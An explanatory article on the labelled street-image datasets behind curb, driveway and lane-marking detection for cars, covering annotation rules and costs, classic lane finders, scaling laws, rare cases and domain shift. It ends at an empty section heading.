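# Labelled image datasets behind the recognition of curbs, driveways and lane markings, and the weaknesses they bring

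## What a car's camera must tell apart, and what a labelled image is

Labelled image datasets for driving are collections of street pictures in which a person or a program has recorded what each part shows, such as which pixels belong to a curb or which line is the edge of a lane. Engineers call each of these records a label, or an annotation. They use the labelled pictures to train perception models, programs that turn a car's camera images into a description of the road. Most new cars in the United States now have at least one function that depends on such a model. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the research organisation MITRE of new cars with lane keeping assist, which steers a drifting car back into its lane. Their share rose from 1.4 percent in model year 2015 to 86.3 percent in model year 2023.

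Curbs, driveways and lane markings together indicate where a car may go. People tell the three apart without noticing, but a single camera image contains surprisingly little information for doing so.

### A step, a gap and a strip of paint

A curb is a low step, often in the same grey as the road beside it. *CurbNet* (2024), which describes a curb detector for laser scanners, identifies the slight rise above the road as a curb's main distinguishing feature and notes that cameras do not directly supply accurate depth. In *Road Curb Detection and Localization with Monocular Forward-view Vehicle Camera*, Panev, Vicente and colleagues (2020) built a parking aid that used one front camera, so they had to find the curb by its outline. This outline consists of three parallel edges that bound the upright front and the flat top. They found curbs difficult to detect because they are small and their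 shape and surface vary a great deal with weather, paving material and paint.

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a camera of 1280 by 720 pixels with a 90-degree field of view. In an image from such a camera, a 12-centimetre curb 20 metres ahead is about four pixels tall. An upright object of height h at distance D is f·h/D pixels tall, where f, the focal length in pixels, is 640 for this camera.

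Those four pixels could also show a flat painted stripe. If the curb runs straight along the road, 2 metres to the right of the camera, its upright face covers exactly the same area in the image as a stripe 19 centimetres wide, painted outward from the curb's foot. (The top edge of the curb lies on the same line of sight as a point on flat ground 2 × 1.4/(1.4 − 0.12) = 2.19 metres to the side.) Because the outlines are the same, a recognition system has to tell the two apart by shading, texture, surroundings and changes from one frame to the next.

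A driveway is a surface that cars may drive on but not a lane of the road. Where it meets the street, builders lower the curb to road level, making a curb cut. The step almost disappears there, its edges merge, and the paving beyond may match the road, the sidewalk or neither. Pedestrian crossings also have curb cuts, but cars must not drive up these. The useful clues for telling the two apart are elsewhere in the image, such as a garage door or the stripes of the crossing.

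Lane markings have no height. *Certified Control* (2021), a design for checking a self-driving car's perception, contrasts them with physical obstacles. It describes following lane lines as a social convention and treats the lines as signs whose interpretation does not reduce to physical properties. A white strip on asphalt is a lane marking because a road authority put it there to be one, so a strip of the same width and brightness that got there some other way may produce nearly the same pixels without being a lane marking.

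### Shadows, seams and worn paint

Many things on a street can look like lane markings. Zhang and colleagues modelled 14 kinds of these and related disturbances in a driving simulator. Low sun casts the long shadow of a fence or street lamp across the road. Light passing between the bars of a railing is even easier to mistake for paint, because it forms bright lines on the asphalt that are close to paint in shape and colour. Some road repairs leave long, straight seams, and hard braking leaves tyre marks. On a wet road at night, the reflections of street lamps are white and yellow, the usual colours of lane paint.

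Carmakers give their customers similar warnings. Nissan warns Leaf owners that its Steering Assist could detect shadows, wheel ruts, seams or lines left by road repairs as lane markers. Polestar says kerbs, joints in the road surface and strong shadows can cause problems for its Pilot Assist. Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* lists worn markings, old markings that still show, and pavement seams.

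Zhang and colleagues trained seven lane detectors on undisturbed simulated images, then tested them with and without the disturbances. They counted a lane point as correct if it fell within 20 pixels of the labelled point. Shadows lowered accuracy by 7.20 percentage points on average, and road damage, which included cracks, repairs and tyre marks, lowered it by 2.59. But on the F1 score, which counts whole lanes and also penalises detecting lanes that don't exist, reflections did slightly more harm than shadows (about 13.4 points against 12.8, averaged over the seven detectors). Because the researchers designed these rendered scenes to deceive the detectors, the figures are better for ranking hazards than for predicting how often a car will fail on an ordinary road.

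Worn paint causes the opposite problem, a real line that is hard to see. Yang and colleagues studied 39,800 seconds of real driving in 13 production models from three manufacturers, all from a collection of difficult drives. They ran openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, alongside each car's own system. Openpilot's confidence in the lane lines was low in 8 percent of seconds on clear markings, 13 percent on faded ones, 18 percent on low-contrast ones and 24 percent where something hid the paint. These differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for speed, traffic and other conditions, so the pattern is only suggestive. Their firmer result is an estimate that the cars' dashboards showed the lane as lost in only 47 percent of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive.

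Image models can also mistake other things for curbs. *Can Foundation Models Reliably Identify Spatial Hazards?* (Sheng, Hamilton-Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) tested general-purpose image models on 2,133 photographs from lower Manhattan, taken to help blind pedestrians. The models marked sidewalks as curbs, and in pictures with no curb they marked windowsills and café barriers instead. A car's camera has a different view because it sits in the road, and newer models may do better, but a driving model also has to avoid confusing curbs with sidewalks.

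Missing a curb causes different problems from detecting one that is not there. A parking system that mistakes a curb for flat ground drives the tyre or bumper into it, which is why Panev and colleagues wanted almost no missed curbs and distances accurate to the centimetre. Tesla warns that its Autopark is unlikely to work as intended if the curb is not made of stone or the car cannot detect it. A car that mistakes a shadow for a curb may stop short or park too far out. At a driveway, a model that follows the curb as the edge of the road can follow it round the corner and off the street, and one that misses the curb cut cannot tell where to turn in.

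A false or lost lane line matters more because the car is usually moving fast. On March 23, 2018, in Mountain View, California, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot moved left into the paved wedge between the highway lanes and an exit ramp and hit the crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver died. In *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as Autopilot steering into the wedge "due to system limitations" and the driver relying too much on the system while distracted, probably by a phone game. Why Autopilot steered there is less certain. The Almanac, a local newspaper, reported that faded paint may have been responsible but that NTSB staff could not say for sure because the crash had destroyed the video. According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*,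 the staff thought the likely cause was a combination of faded lines, bright sun on the cameras and a vehicle ahead.

### One image, from the lens to the steering wheel

A car's camera might photograph a residential street with a broken centre line, a curb on the right with a driveway halfway along it, and the shadow of a lamp post across the lane. The computer receives this picture as a grid of 1280 by 720 pixels with three colour values each, which makes about 2.8 million numbers between 0 and 255, none of which stands for "curb".

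The perception model turns the grid into something a planning program can use. One way is segmentation, which assigns every pixel a class, such as road, curb, driveway or marking. Another is lane detection, which returns only the position and course of the lane boundaries. Zhang and colleagues sort lane detectors into five families. One family segments the image and collects the lane pixels. Another finds key points and joins them into lines. A third starts from preset candidate lines and shifts them into place. A fourth goes through the image row by row and picks the most likely position of the lane in each. The fifth predicts the coefficients of a curve directly.

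The planner works in metres, so software has to convert positions in the image into positions on the road. With one camera, this usually requires an assumption, and Panev and colleagues assume that the road is perfectly flat. A road point y pixels below the horizon is then f·H/y away, where H is the camera's height. For the camera above, a point 45 pixels below the horizon is about 20 metres away, and an error of one pixel there shifts the calculated position by about 45 centimetres.

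In the simplest design, the planner then draws a path midway between the left and right boundaries, and a controller steers the car along it. If the lamp post's shadow pulls the left boundary 60 centimetres out of place, the path moves by 30. Zhang and colleagues counted a sideways deviation of more than 28.5 centimetres within 2.5 seconds as a failure, a limit they took from US traffic policy. In their simulator, openpilot exceeded that limit in 92.31 percent of frames in the road-damage scenes, and in one scene with tyre marks it drove the car into a wall.

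They also built a small version, a toy vehicle on a tabletop road with a lane detector that computed the centre of the lane. Every half second the program checked whether that centre lay in the middle fifth of the image and turned the vehicle if it did not. The toy completed 32 of 40 runs on plain roads and 9 of 40 when the researchers added shadows or damaged-looking surfaces. Production cars use far more elaborate planners, which can compare successive frames and reject implausible lines, but these planners still start from the perception model's output.

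### Learning from the label

A modern perception model learns to recognise curbs from labelled examples, not from a hand-written rule. Training on these examples sets the model's weights, a large set of adjustable numbers. This method is called supervised learning, and the labels provide the supervision.

To label the residential street, an annotator uses a drawing tool to click around the edges of the curb, the driveway and the centre line, enclosing each in a polygon. Sheng and colleagues had every curb in their photographs outlined this way because a rectangle around a slanting curb would include a lot of road and sidewalk. For lane detection, annotators more often place points along each line. Each dataset's rules determine which classes are available and whether a curb cut counts as curb.

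Now the model makes its guess. For one pixel on the curb's face, an untrained or half-trained model might give 60 percent to road, 30 percent to curb and the rest to other classes. The label for that pixel is "curb". A formula known as the loss turns the gap between guess and label into one number. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled class, here −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. Had the model given curb 90 percent, the loss would be about 0.11. The training program averages this over all the pixels, works out how the average would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

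new weights = old weights − (step size) × (slope of the loss)

Training then moves to the next image. After many passes through the training data, the losses are small, and the model gives "curb" a high probability where the annotators drew curbs. Zhang and colleagues define the goal of training a lane detector as finding the weights that give the smallest expected gap between predicted and labelled lane positions over the training data.

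That formula does not include the street itself. If the annotator had coloured the driveway as sidewalk, the loss would fall as the model learned to make the same mistake.

### Why some images stay out of training

A low loss on the training images is weak evidence that a model will work on new ones, because a model with enough weights can nearly memorise the images it was trained on. Developers therefore judge the model on a test set of labelled images that were not used in training.

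The share of pixels labelled correctly is a misleading score when curbs are scarce, a scarcity that *CurbNet* also lists among the main difficulties of finding curbs in laser scans. If curbs fill one percent of the pixels, a model that never reports a curb still labels 99 percent of them correctly. For segmentation, researchers therefore often use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that prediction and label share, divided by the area that either of them covers. A perfect match scores 100 percent, and the model that never reports a curb scores zero. In the Manhattan test, the best unmodified model reached an average of 36.0 percent. Sheng and colleagues raised that to 40.3 percent by keeping only the most confident of any overlapping detections.

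Even a fair test set measures a detector's performance only on roads like the ones in its images. Zhang and colleagues tested a lane detector trained on TuSimple, a set of highway images. Its F1 score was 96.77 percent on TuSimple's own test images but 48.34 percent on the researchers' simulated scenes. Some of that drop occurred because the simulated roads were harder, since a smaller version of the same detector, trained on the simulated images, scored only 53.80 percent on the undisturbed scenes. A developer who had seen only the TuSimple score would have expected a nearly faultless detector.

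Someone might deliberately make the car go wrong either before its model is trained or afterwards. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish attacks on the data, on the model and on the input. Poisoning is an attack on the data: someone changes images or labels before training, and training then builds the fault into the model and every car that runs it. A test-time attack changes only the images the finished model receives, for example with a patch on the road surface that resembles dirt. Removing the patch ends that attack, whereas a poisoned model stays faulty until its developers repair or replace it.

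## From hand-written lane finders to hand-labelled street images

From the mid-1980s until about 2012, engineers wrote the rules by hand for most programs that found lanes in camera images, so these programs had no training data to mislabel or poison. A typical program searched the image for the sharp changes in brightness that paint produces, fitted lines to them and passed the lines to the steering. Aly (2014), in *Real time Detection of Lane Markers in Urban Streets*, notes that most of this work dealt with highways, where the task is easier than in a city.

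### Edges and votes

Edge detection finds the places where brightness changes abruptly. Suppose a row of pixels crosses a painted line and has the values 90, 92, 91, 200, 205, 203, 93 and 90. Subtracting each value from the next gives 2, −1, 109, 5, −2, −110 and −3. The 109 marks the left edge of the paint and the −110 marks the right edge. The program does the same down the columns, then combines the horizontal difference gx and the vertical difference gy into an edge strength, √(gx² + gy²). John Canny's 1986 detector first smooths the image to suppress noise. After computing edge strengths, it thins every edge to one pixel wide and discards weak edges that do not connect to strong ones.

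This leaves a scatter of edge pixels, and the program still has to work out which of them lie on the same line. The Hough transform does this by voting. It describes a line by its distance ρ from the corner of the image and the angle θ of the perpendicular from that corner to the line:

ρ = x cos θ + y sin θ

Many lines pass through each edge pixel, one for each angle. The program therefore goes through the angles in small steps, calculates ρ for each and adds a vote to the table cell for that angle and ρ. For example, three edge pixels might lie at (100, 100), (60, 140) and (20, 180). At an angle of 0 degrees, their distances are 100, 60 and 20, so they vote for three different lines. At 45 degrees, all three give a distance of 141, so that cell gets three votes. A painted line in a real image can put hundreds of votes into one cell, and the program reports the cells with the most votes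 as lines. The method also finds dashed lines, because the votes from separate dashes go into the same cell.

Aly's own lane finder, which dates from 2008, is a late example of this approach. It first converts the image into a view from above, on the assumption that the road is flat. Lane lines that seemed to converge at the horizon then run parallel, and they are vertical as long as the car is driving along its lane. Next, the program passes a filter over this view to pick out bright vertical strips about 3 inches wide. From left to right the filter has the profile

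f(x) = (1/σ²) · (1 − x²/σ²) · exp(−x²/2σ²)

where x is the distance from the filter's centre and σ sets the width of strip it responds to. The profile is positive in the middle and negative on both sides, so an evenly coloured surface cancels out to zero, while a bright strip of the right width on a dark road gives a high value.

The program keeps the strongest 2.5 percent of the filtered pixels. Since the lines are now almost vertical, Aly could simplify the Hough transform to adding up each column and looking for peaks. RANSAC then refines each peak by repeatedly picking a few of the remaining pixels at random, fitting a curve through them and keeping the curve with the best score. A curve scores well if it runs through many strong pixels, and it loses points for being short or bent. The program ran at 50 images per second on an ordinary computer of the time.

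### Where the rules broke

Each of these steps relies on an assumption about what a lane line looks like. The assumption that paint contrasts with the road fails when the paint is worn. If wear dims the paint in the example above from 200 to 110 on asphalt of about 90, the edge shrinks from 110 to 20, and many shadows and repairs have stronger edges than that. Aly's program also kept a fixed share of pixels, about 480 of the 19,200 in its view from above. Stronger features elsewhere on the street could therefore displace a faded line, and the program kept about 480 pixels even when the street had no lines.

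The assumption that lines are vertical fails on curves. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, a lane line shifts about 2 metres sideways over 20 metres (20² / (2 × 100)). This spreads its pixels over many columns, so no column has a high total. The curve-fitting step can recover a gentle bend, but it starts from a straight line and its scoring favours straight results. A final check replaces any very curved result with a straight line.

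Curbs don't fit the assumption that everything lies flat on the road. The view from above places a curb's top edge too far out, as calculated in the previous section, so the curb's upright face can be mistaken for a strip of paint.

Aly tested his program against 1,224 frames from four drives, in which he had marked 4,172 lane boundaries by hand. When set to detect only the two boundaries of the car's own lane, the program found 96.34 percent of them. Its false positive rate was 11.57 percent overall but 38.38 percent on one drive. Aly traced the higher rate to stretches where the car was in the right-hand lane of a street with no painted line on that side, and the program reported the curb as a painted line. He did not consider this a real problem, because a curb is also a lane boundary. That is fair if the car only has to stay in its lane, but parking or pulling into a driveway requires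 distinguishing a painted line from a raised curb.

Engineers who used laser scanners to find curbs had similar problems. Bai, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *How to Build a Curb Dataset with LiDAR Data for Autonomous Driving*, report that hand-written methods failed at crossroads, roundabouts and curbs less than 10 centimetres high, and had many settings that did not carry over from one place to another. *CurbNet* adds that the steps run in sequence, so a mistake in an early step damages all the later ones. Aly's lane finder has the same weakness, since the curve-fitting stage cannot recover a line that the filter has discarded.

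### A network that learned from 1,200 drawn roads

Two decades before Aly's program, Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University had already built a driving program that learned its own rules. *ALVINN* describes a small neural network, a program made of simple units joined by adjustable weights, that steered a converted Chevrolet van. Its main input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels. It also received a coarse grid of distances from a laser range finder and a signal for whether the road had last been lighter or darker than its surroundings. These inputs fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 45 outputs, one for each steering direction from sharp left to sharp right. The network had about 36,600 weights, very few by later standards.

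Each training picture was labelled with the steering curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road 7 metres ahead, and nobody marked the edges of the road. Pomerleau considered real pictures too difficult to collect, because the network needed many varied ones and any change in the camera's angle would have meant starting again. He instead wrote a program that drew 1,200 artificial roads and, because it had drawn them, could also supply the correct steering labels. After 40 passes through these pictures, ALVINN chose a direction within two steps of the correct one on about 90 percent of new artificial roads.

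On a real path, 400 metres through a wooded part of the campus in sunny autumn weather, it drove the van accurately at half a metre per second. A hand-written program from the same university had recently driven the course about as well at twice the speed, though on a faster computer. On this evidence the learned system was no better at driving. Its advantage was in labour. Training took half an hour, while the university's other groups had needed many months of writing and tuning to reach a similar standard. (The half hour does not include the time Pomerleau spent on the program that drew the roads.)

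ALVINN was also an early example of how strongly the choice of training pictures shapes a model. When all the artificial roads had the same width, the intermediate units came to respond to whole roads in particular positions. When the widths varied, units developed that responded to a single edge of the road. In Pomerleau's words, "the data, not the programmer, determines the salient image features". He expected that a network whose training pictures lacked variety would drive poorly in new conditions, and that one trained only on accurate driving would not have learned to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

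By 1990 Pomerleau had stopped using the drawn roads. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) reported that ALVINN could learn a new kind of road in under five minutes by watching a human drive, and that it had driven at up to 20 miles per hour. Even so, hand-written lane finders remained the usual choice for another two decades.

### Street pictures from fifty cities

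In the early 2010s, much larger neural networks overtook hand-written rules in general image recognition. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) attributes much of this success to large public collections of labelled images. There was no comparable collection for street scenes. CamVid, from Cambridge in England, had 701 labelled images. A set from the carmaker Daimler had 500, and various research groups had labelled about 700 images from KITTI, recorded in Karlsruhe. Each of the three sets came from a single city.

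For Cityscapes, the researchers drove through 50 cities, most of them in Germany, between spring and autumn. They deliberately left out heavy rain and snow. Annotators labelled 5,000 images finely, tracing every object closely, and another 20,000 coarsely, with rough polygons. Of the finely labelled images, 2,975 were for training, 500 for checking a model during development and 1,525 for the test set, whose labels the researchers withheld. Each city went into only one of the three groups, which kept the test streets out of training.

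Training on the larger collection also gave good results on images from other datasets. Cordts and colleagues trained a model on Cityscapes alone and tested it on CamVid, where it correctly identified an average of 72.6 percent of each class's pixels, compared with a previous published best of 62.9 percent. On two sets of KITTI images, the model scored 70.9 and 81.2 percent, against earlier bests of 61.6 and 82.2. Developers had tuned the earlier models to the dataset being tested.

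Other collections were larger or more varied. In 2017 the street-photography platform Mapillary released Vistas, which has 25,000 finely labelled images. In *The Mapillary Vistas Dataset for Semantic Understanding of Street Scenes*, Neuhold, Ollmann and colleagues say they selected the images from about 140 million that the platform's users had taken on every continent except Antarctica. Many were taken with phones, tablets or action cameras, in snow, fog and darkness as well as sunshine. The team sometimes chose new images by running a model trained on those already labelled and picking the ones on which it did worst. BDD100K, a 2018 set of images taken from the driver's viewpoint, has 70,000 images for training, 10,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing, according to Sheng and colleagues. For lane detection alone, researchers mostly used TuSimple, with 3,626 training images, and CULane,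 in which the labels record the course of lane lines rather than the class of every pixel.

### What the labels leave out

A model can learn only the distinctions in its labels. Cityscapes has 30 classes, and researchers normally use 19 of them for training and testing. Neither "curb" nor "lane marking" is a class. Cordts and colleagues told their annotators to label road markings as part of the road. A curb is labelled as part of the sidewalk behind it, or may be labelled "terrain" if there is grass behind it.

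On the residential street from the previous section, an annotator who followed these rules would therefore give the broken centre line, the asphalt and the lamp post's shadow the same label. Training on these labels pushes a model to treat white paint and bare asphalt alike. The model has no output for the curb, and adding more images labelled the same way would not give it one.

A planner could not solve this by treating the border between road and sidewalk as the curb, because that border continues past every driveway, where there is no step. The model would return much the same result for a curb cut as for a 12-centimetre curb, although only the curb will damage a tyre.

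The driveway itself has no class either, so the annotator has to decide whether it looks more like road, parking area or sidewalk. The rules also include a fallback class, "ground", for horizontal surfaces that are hard to classify, for instance because they have two purposes. The researchers left this class out of the benchmark, so a model trained in the usual way would learn nothing from driveways labelled as "ground".

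Cordts and colleagues selected classes by how often they occurred, how much they mattered for driving, how much work they took to label and whether they matched earlier datasets. A separate class for curbs would have added a lot of work and little information about how well models recognise cars and pedestrians. These choices cause problems when a developer trains a model on the same images for a different purpose, such as parking.

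Vistas makes finer distinctions. Version 1.2 has 66 classes, including "curb" and "curb cut", and Mapillary increased the number to 124 in 2021 with version 2.0. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmseg.datasets.mapillary*, part of an open-source segmentation package, lists the classes in both versions.

| Part of the street | Cityscapes | Vistas 1.2 | Vistas 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curb | part of sidewalk or terrain | own class | own class |
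| Curb cut | no class | own class | own class |
| Driveway | no class | no class | own class |
| Lane marking | part of road | 2 classes | 24 classes |

The 24 marking classes separate dashed lines from continuous ones, and stop lines from arrows, bicycle symbols and lettering. One class is for markings the annotator could not identify.

Mapillary's *Upgrading to Vistas 2.0* reports that the company had the same 25,000 images labelled again. Driveways, which had been part of some other class in version 1.2, got their own class in version 2.0, so a model trained on the new labels could learn to tell the two apart. A developer who doesn't need the detail can merge 24 marking classes into one with a few lines of code, but splitting one class into 24 requires someone to look at every image again.

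### Working years per million images

Labelling and checking one finely annotated Cityscapes image took more than 1.5 hours on average. Neuhold and colleagues report nearly the same for Vistas. Each of their 69 annotators finished about 5.1 images a day, or one every 94 minutes, including about 15 minutes for a colleague to check it. At that rate, the 25,000 Vistas images took about 39,000 hours, or nearly 20 working years of 2,000 hours each.

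Finely labelling a million images at 1.5 hours each would take one person 1.5 million hours, or 750 working years. A team the size of Mapillary's would need about 11 years.

Coarse labels take much less time. Cordts and colleagues set a limit of 7 minutes per image. At that rate, a million images would take about 117,000 hours, or 58 working years. The 20,000 coarse images actually took 1,300 hours, just under 4 minutes each, and at that speed a million would take 32.5 working years. Cityscapes' *Fine annotations* page acknowledges that Pallas Ludens, a partner outside the research team, contributed to this part of the work.

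Coarse labels save less time than they seem to, because a model also learns less from each one. Cordts and colleagues trained one model on 500 finely labelled images, which had taken 750 hours to label, and another on all 20,000 coarsely labelled ones. The two models had almost the same average IoU (the overlap between prediction and label) in the test, at 58.3 and 58.0 percent. The fine labels therefore gave better results per hour of labelling. A model trained on 3,475 finely labelled images reached 65.3 percent.

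Coarse labels are even less suitable for curbs. The annotators' only firm rule was that a polygon must not include pixels from a second class, so they could work fastest by staying well inside each object and leaving a strip along its edge unlabelled. The coarse polygons cover 67.5 percent of the pixels, compared with 97.1 percent for the fine ones, and the researchers note that information is missing near object boundaries. A distant curb is only a few pixels tall, so an annotator spending 4 minutes per image would probably leave it in the unlabelled strip. The label sets with classes for curbs and curb cuts therefore depend on slow, expensive fine labelling.

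### Curbs in short supply

Researchers repeatedly found little labelled data for training or testing curb detectors. Sheng and colleagues counted 331 labelled curbs in ADE20K, a widely used collection of everyday scenes. The curb datasets they found online had fewer than 500 images each, with labels of uneven quality. They therefore built their own set of 2,133 photographs, 1,620 of them with curbs.

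That scarcity partly reflects their need for a pedestrian's view, which led them to set aside BDD100K because it shows the street from the driver's position. That position suits driving software, and Vistas had also had a curb class since 2017, so developers of such software had more labelled curbs available than these counts suggest. There was still no large image collection made for curbs, with close attention to low, broken or oddly shaped ones.

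The shortage was clearer in laser data. *CurbNet* states that three of the best-known driving datasets, nuScenes, KITTI and SemanticKITTI, had no curb labels. The public curb datasets it lists contained 200, 5,224 and 6,220 laser scans. Its developers used software to label curbs in 7,100 SemanticKITTI scans, then corrected the labels by hand. They called the result the largest dataset of its kind that they knew of.

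Bai and colleagues had released a larger one three years earlier, with 23,201 scans and 55,013 separate stretches of curb, also labelled by software. Both teams drew on the same eleven SemanticKITTI recordings, so the larger set has more scans but hardly any more streets. *CurbNet*'s developers used only a selection of the scans because consecutive ones are very similar, and training on near-copies makes a model more likely to memorise them. For a car that has to cope with curbs in other countries, both scan counts overstate the variety in the data. Laser scans also cannot train a camera model directly, because their labels belong to points in space, and someone first has to transfer the labels to the pixels of a matching image.

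The difference between markings and curbs also arises because curbs are harder to label. Bai and colleagues note that lane paint stands out from the road by its colour, while curbs vary in colour and are consistent mainly in position and shape. An annotator can quickly trace a white line in a single picture, but a curb behind parked cars may be visible only in pieces, so Bai and colleagues combined many scans of the same street before labelling it.

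On September 22, 2026, the German research centre FZI released FZI-AURA, a dataset of matching camera, laser and radar recordings from real traffic. idw's *Einfach bessere Daten* (2026), an announcement on a German science news service, stresses that companies may use the data commercially, which the licences of many other datasets forbid. FZI is publishing the recordings first and adding the labels in stages, which will include boxes around objects and a class for each laser point, such as road or vehicle. Until the labels are complete, developers training a curb detector on FZI-AURA will have to label the curbs themselves.

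## Why the demand rose from thousands of images to millions

Developers wanted far more images than the few thousand in Cityscapes because a model's error falls slowly as its training set grows. They needed still more to cover rare sights and unfamiliar places. But the largest figures often count video frames or images that software labelled, and some tasks need only a few thousand images.

### Ten times the images for half the error

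A scaling law is a formula, fitted to measurements, for how a model's error falls as its training data grows. Its usual form is

error = a · n^(−b)

where n is the number of training images, a sets the overall level of error and b sets how quickly the error falls. To halve the error, a developer has to multiply n by 2^(1/b). If b is 0.3, this factor is about 10.

Suppose a model trained on 10,000 images gets 8 percent of its answers wrong. It would need about 100,000 images to reach 4 percent, a million to reach 2 percent and 10 million to reach 1 percent. At the pace of the Cityscapes annotators, labelling 10 million images finely would take 7,500 working years.

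The value of 0.3 is close to one measured on ordinary photographs. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained models on growing portions of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. The portions ranged from 1 to 800 photographs per category, and the researchers searched for the best model size for each. The share of photographs the models got wrong fell with an exponent b of 0.309, so halving it took 9.4 times the data. The amount of data needed depended partly on how strict the test was. When an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the model's top five guesses, b was 0.488 and halving the error took only 4.1 times the data.

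Better model designs reduced a in these experiments but left b unchanged, so they lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. With b at 0.3, a design that halves a also halves the error, as would ten times the data, but halving it again still takes ten times as much data.

The formula fails for very small datasets. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, the ImageNet models did little better than guess. Hestness and colleagues also expected the error to level off above zero once datasets became large enough, partly because some labels are wrong, although none of their real tasks had reached that point. If annotators disagree about whether a half-lowered curb is a curb cut, adding more images with the same inconsistent labels will not resolve the disagreement.

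### Three hundred million photographs from the web

The largest early test of this idea came from Google, in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017). The researchers trained a model on 300 million web images in 18,291 categories. Software had assigned the labels from web text, links and user feedback, and about 20 percent of them were wrong. Training for only four passes through the images took two months on 50 graphics processors.

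The result was a pretrained model, which has already been trained on general data and which developers then adapt to their own task. Sun and colleagues adapted theirs to segmentation with 10,582 images that had a label for every pixel. The model reached an average IoU of 75.3 percent, compared with 73.6 percent for the same design pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining on ImageNet and then on the 300 million images gave 76.5 percent. Using about 250 times as many general images therefore raised the average IoU by 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points.

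Repeating the pretraining with 10, 30 and 100 million images showed that scores rose with the logarithm of the number of images. Going from 100 to 300 million therefore helped about as much as going from 10 to 30 million, although it took ten times as many additional images. Larger models gained more from the full set than smaller ones did.

*Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) went further, using nearly 3 billion images with partly automatic labels. A model trained on this set did better than one trained on the set of 300 million, even before it had processed 300 million images. The advantage therefore cannot come only from avoiding repeated images, and the greater variety may also have helped.

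These experiments explain why developers wanted huge general collections. They don't show that anyone needs 300 million street images with curbs outlined by hand, because the number of pixel labels stayed at about 10,000 throughout.

### Guessing how many images to order

A developer who wants to reach a certain accuracy has to use the scaling law in reverse, which makes small mistakes larger. Solving the formula for n gives

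n = (a / error)^(1/b)

With b at 0.3, a forecast that puts the error 10 percent too low leads the developer to order 30 percent too few images.

In *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022), Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues studied a model that needed 900,000 ImageNet photographs to reach 67 percent accuracy. They fitted four kinds of curve to its results from up to 600,000 photographs, then extended the curves to predict its accuracy with more. The predictions were off by only 1 to 6 percentage points, but the estimates of how many photographs the model needed were off by 120,000 to 310,000.

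They also simulated orders for segmentation on BDD100K, the set of images from the driver's viewpoint, using 7,000 training images. They started with a tenth of these and used a power law to estimate how many more to add. A single order could bring the total to as little as 49 percent of the images needed. With up to five orders and a new estimate before each, the total was always at least 94 percent.

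A safety margin made up the rest. With five orders placed and a margin tuned on an earlier task, the power law and two similar curves led to totals between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum across all the datasets. The same kind of margin could be very wasteful with a single order. In one task on the nuScenes driving dataset, the power law led to at least 24 times as many images as necessary.

These simulations assumed that the developer picks new images at random and keeps the same model. Under those conditions, buying images in batches is safer than calculating the total in advance.

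### A driveway in one image out of 100,000

An average error can look good while a model fails on almost every example of something rare. Suppose one kind of driveway entrance, perhaps a cobbled gap between two walls, appears in one street image out of 100,000. A developer who collects images at random needs about 10 million of them to get 100 examples:

100 examples × 100,000 images per example = 10,000,000 images

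Since the number found varies by chance, the developer would need nearly 12 million images to be 95 percent sure of getting 100. A random set of 2,975 images, the size of the Cityscapes training set, would have a 97 percent chance of containing none.

Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many road situations that are each rare but together common. One odd driveway hardly affects a car's overall record, but if there are a thousand kinds of rare situation and each appears in one image out of 100,000, about one image in 100 shows one of them.

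Even very large collections have few images of some categories. The 300 million web images that Sun and colleagues used included more than 2 million labelled as flowers but only 131 as train conductors. More than 3,000 of the 18,291 categories had fewer than 100 images each.

Video can make a rare object seem better represented than it is. A camera that records 10 frames a second and takes 5 seconds to pass a driveway produces 50 pictures of it. Two driveways of a rare type therefore yield 100 images, but the model is still trained on only two examples of that type, each in one kind of light.

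A team can collect 10 million images and label only some of them. If a rough detector picked out 10,000 candidates that included 90 of the 100 entrances, annotators would need to check only one image in 1,000. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios worked better than adding randomly chosen ones.

### Roads in another city

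Researchers usually measure a scaling law on test images from the same source as the training images. In another country, the lane lines may be yellow instead of white and the curbs made of a different stone. More images from the original city teach a model little about these differences.

A simplified formula for the error in a new city is

error = a · n^(−b) + d

where d is the extra error caused by the differences between the two cities. Suppose the a · n^(−b) part has fallen to 1 percent and d is 5 percent. Ten times as many images from the original city would then reduce the total only from 6 to about 5.5 percent. A modest number of images from the new city could help more because they reduce d.

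Measuring d is difficult because roads that look different are often also harder to read. Even the detector that Zhang and colleagues trained on their simulated roads did poorly on them. By this rough comparison, training on the wrong roads explains perhaps a tenth of the TuSimple detector's drop in score, and most of the rest comes from the difficulty of the scenes.

Training on varied images can help a model work better in a new place. The Cityscapes model's good results on the streets of Cambridge suggest this, although some of the gain may have come from a better model design. For a developer who plans to sell cars in many countries, 10,000 images from 50 cities are probably more useful than 10,000 from one.

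### Hours of driving without hand-drawn labels

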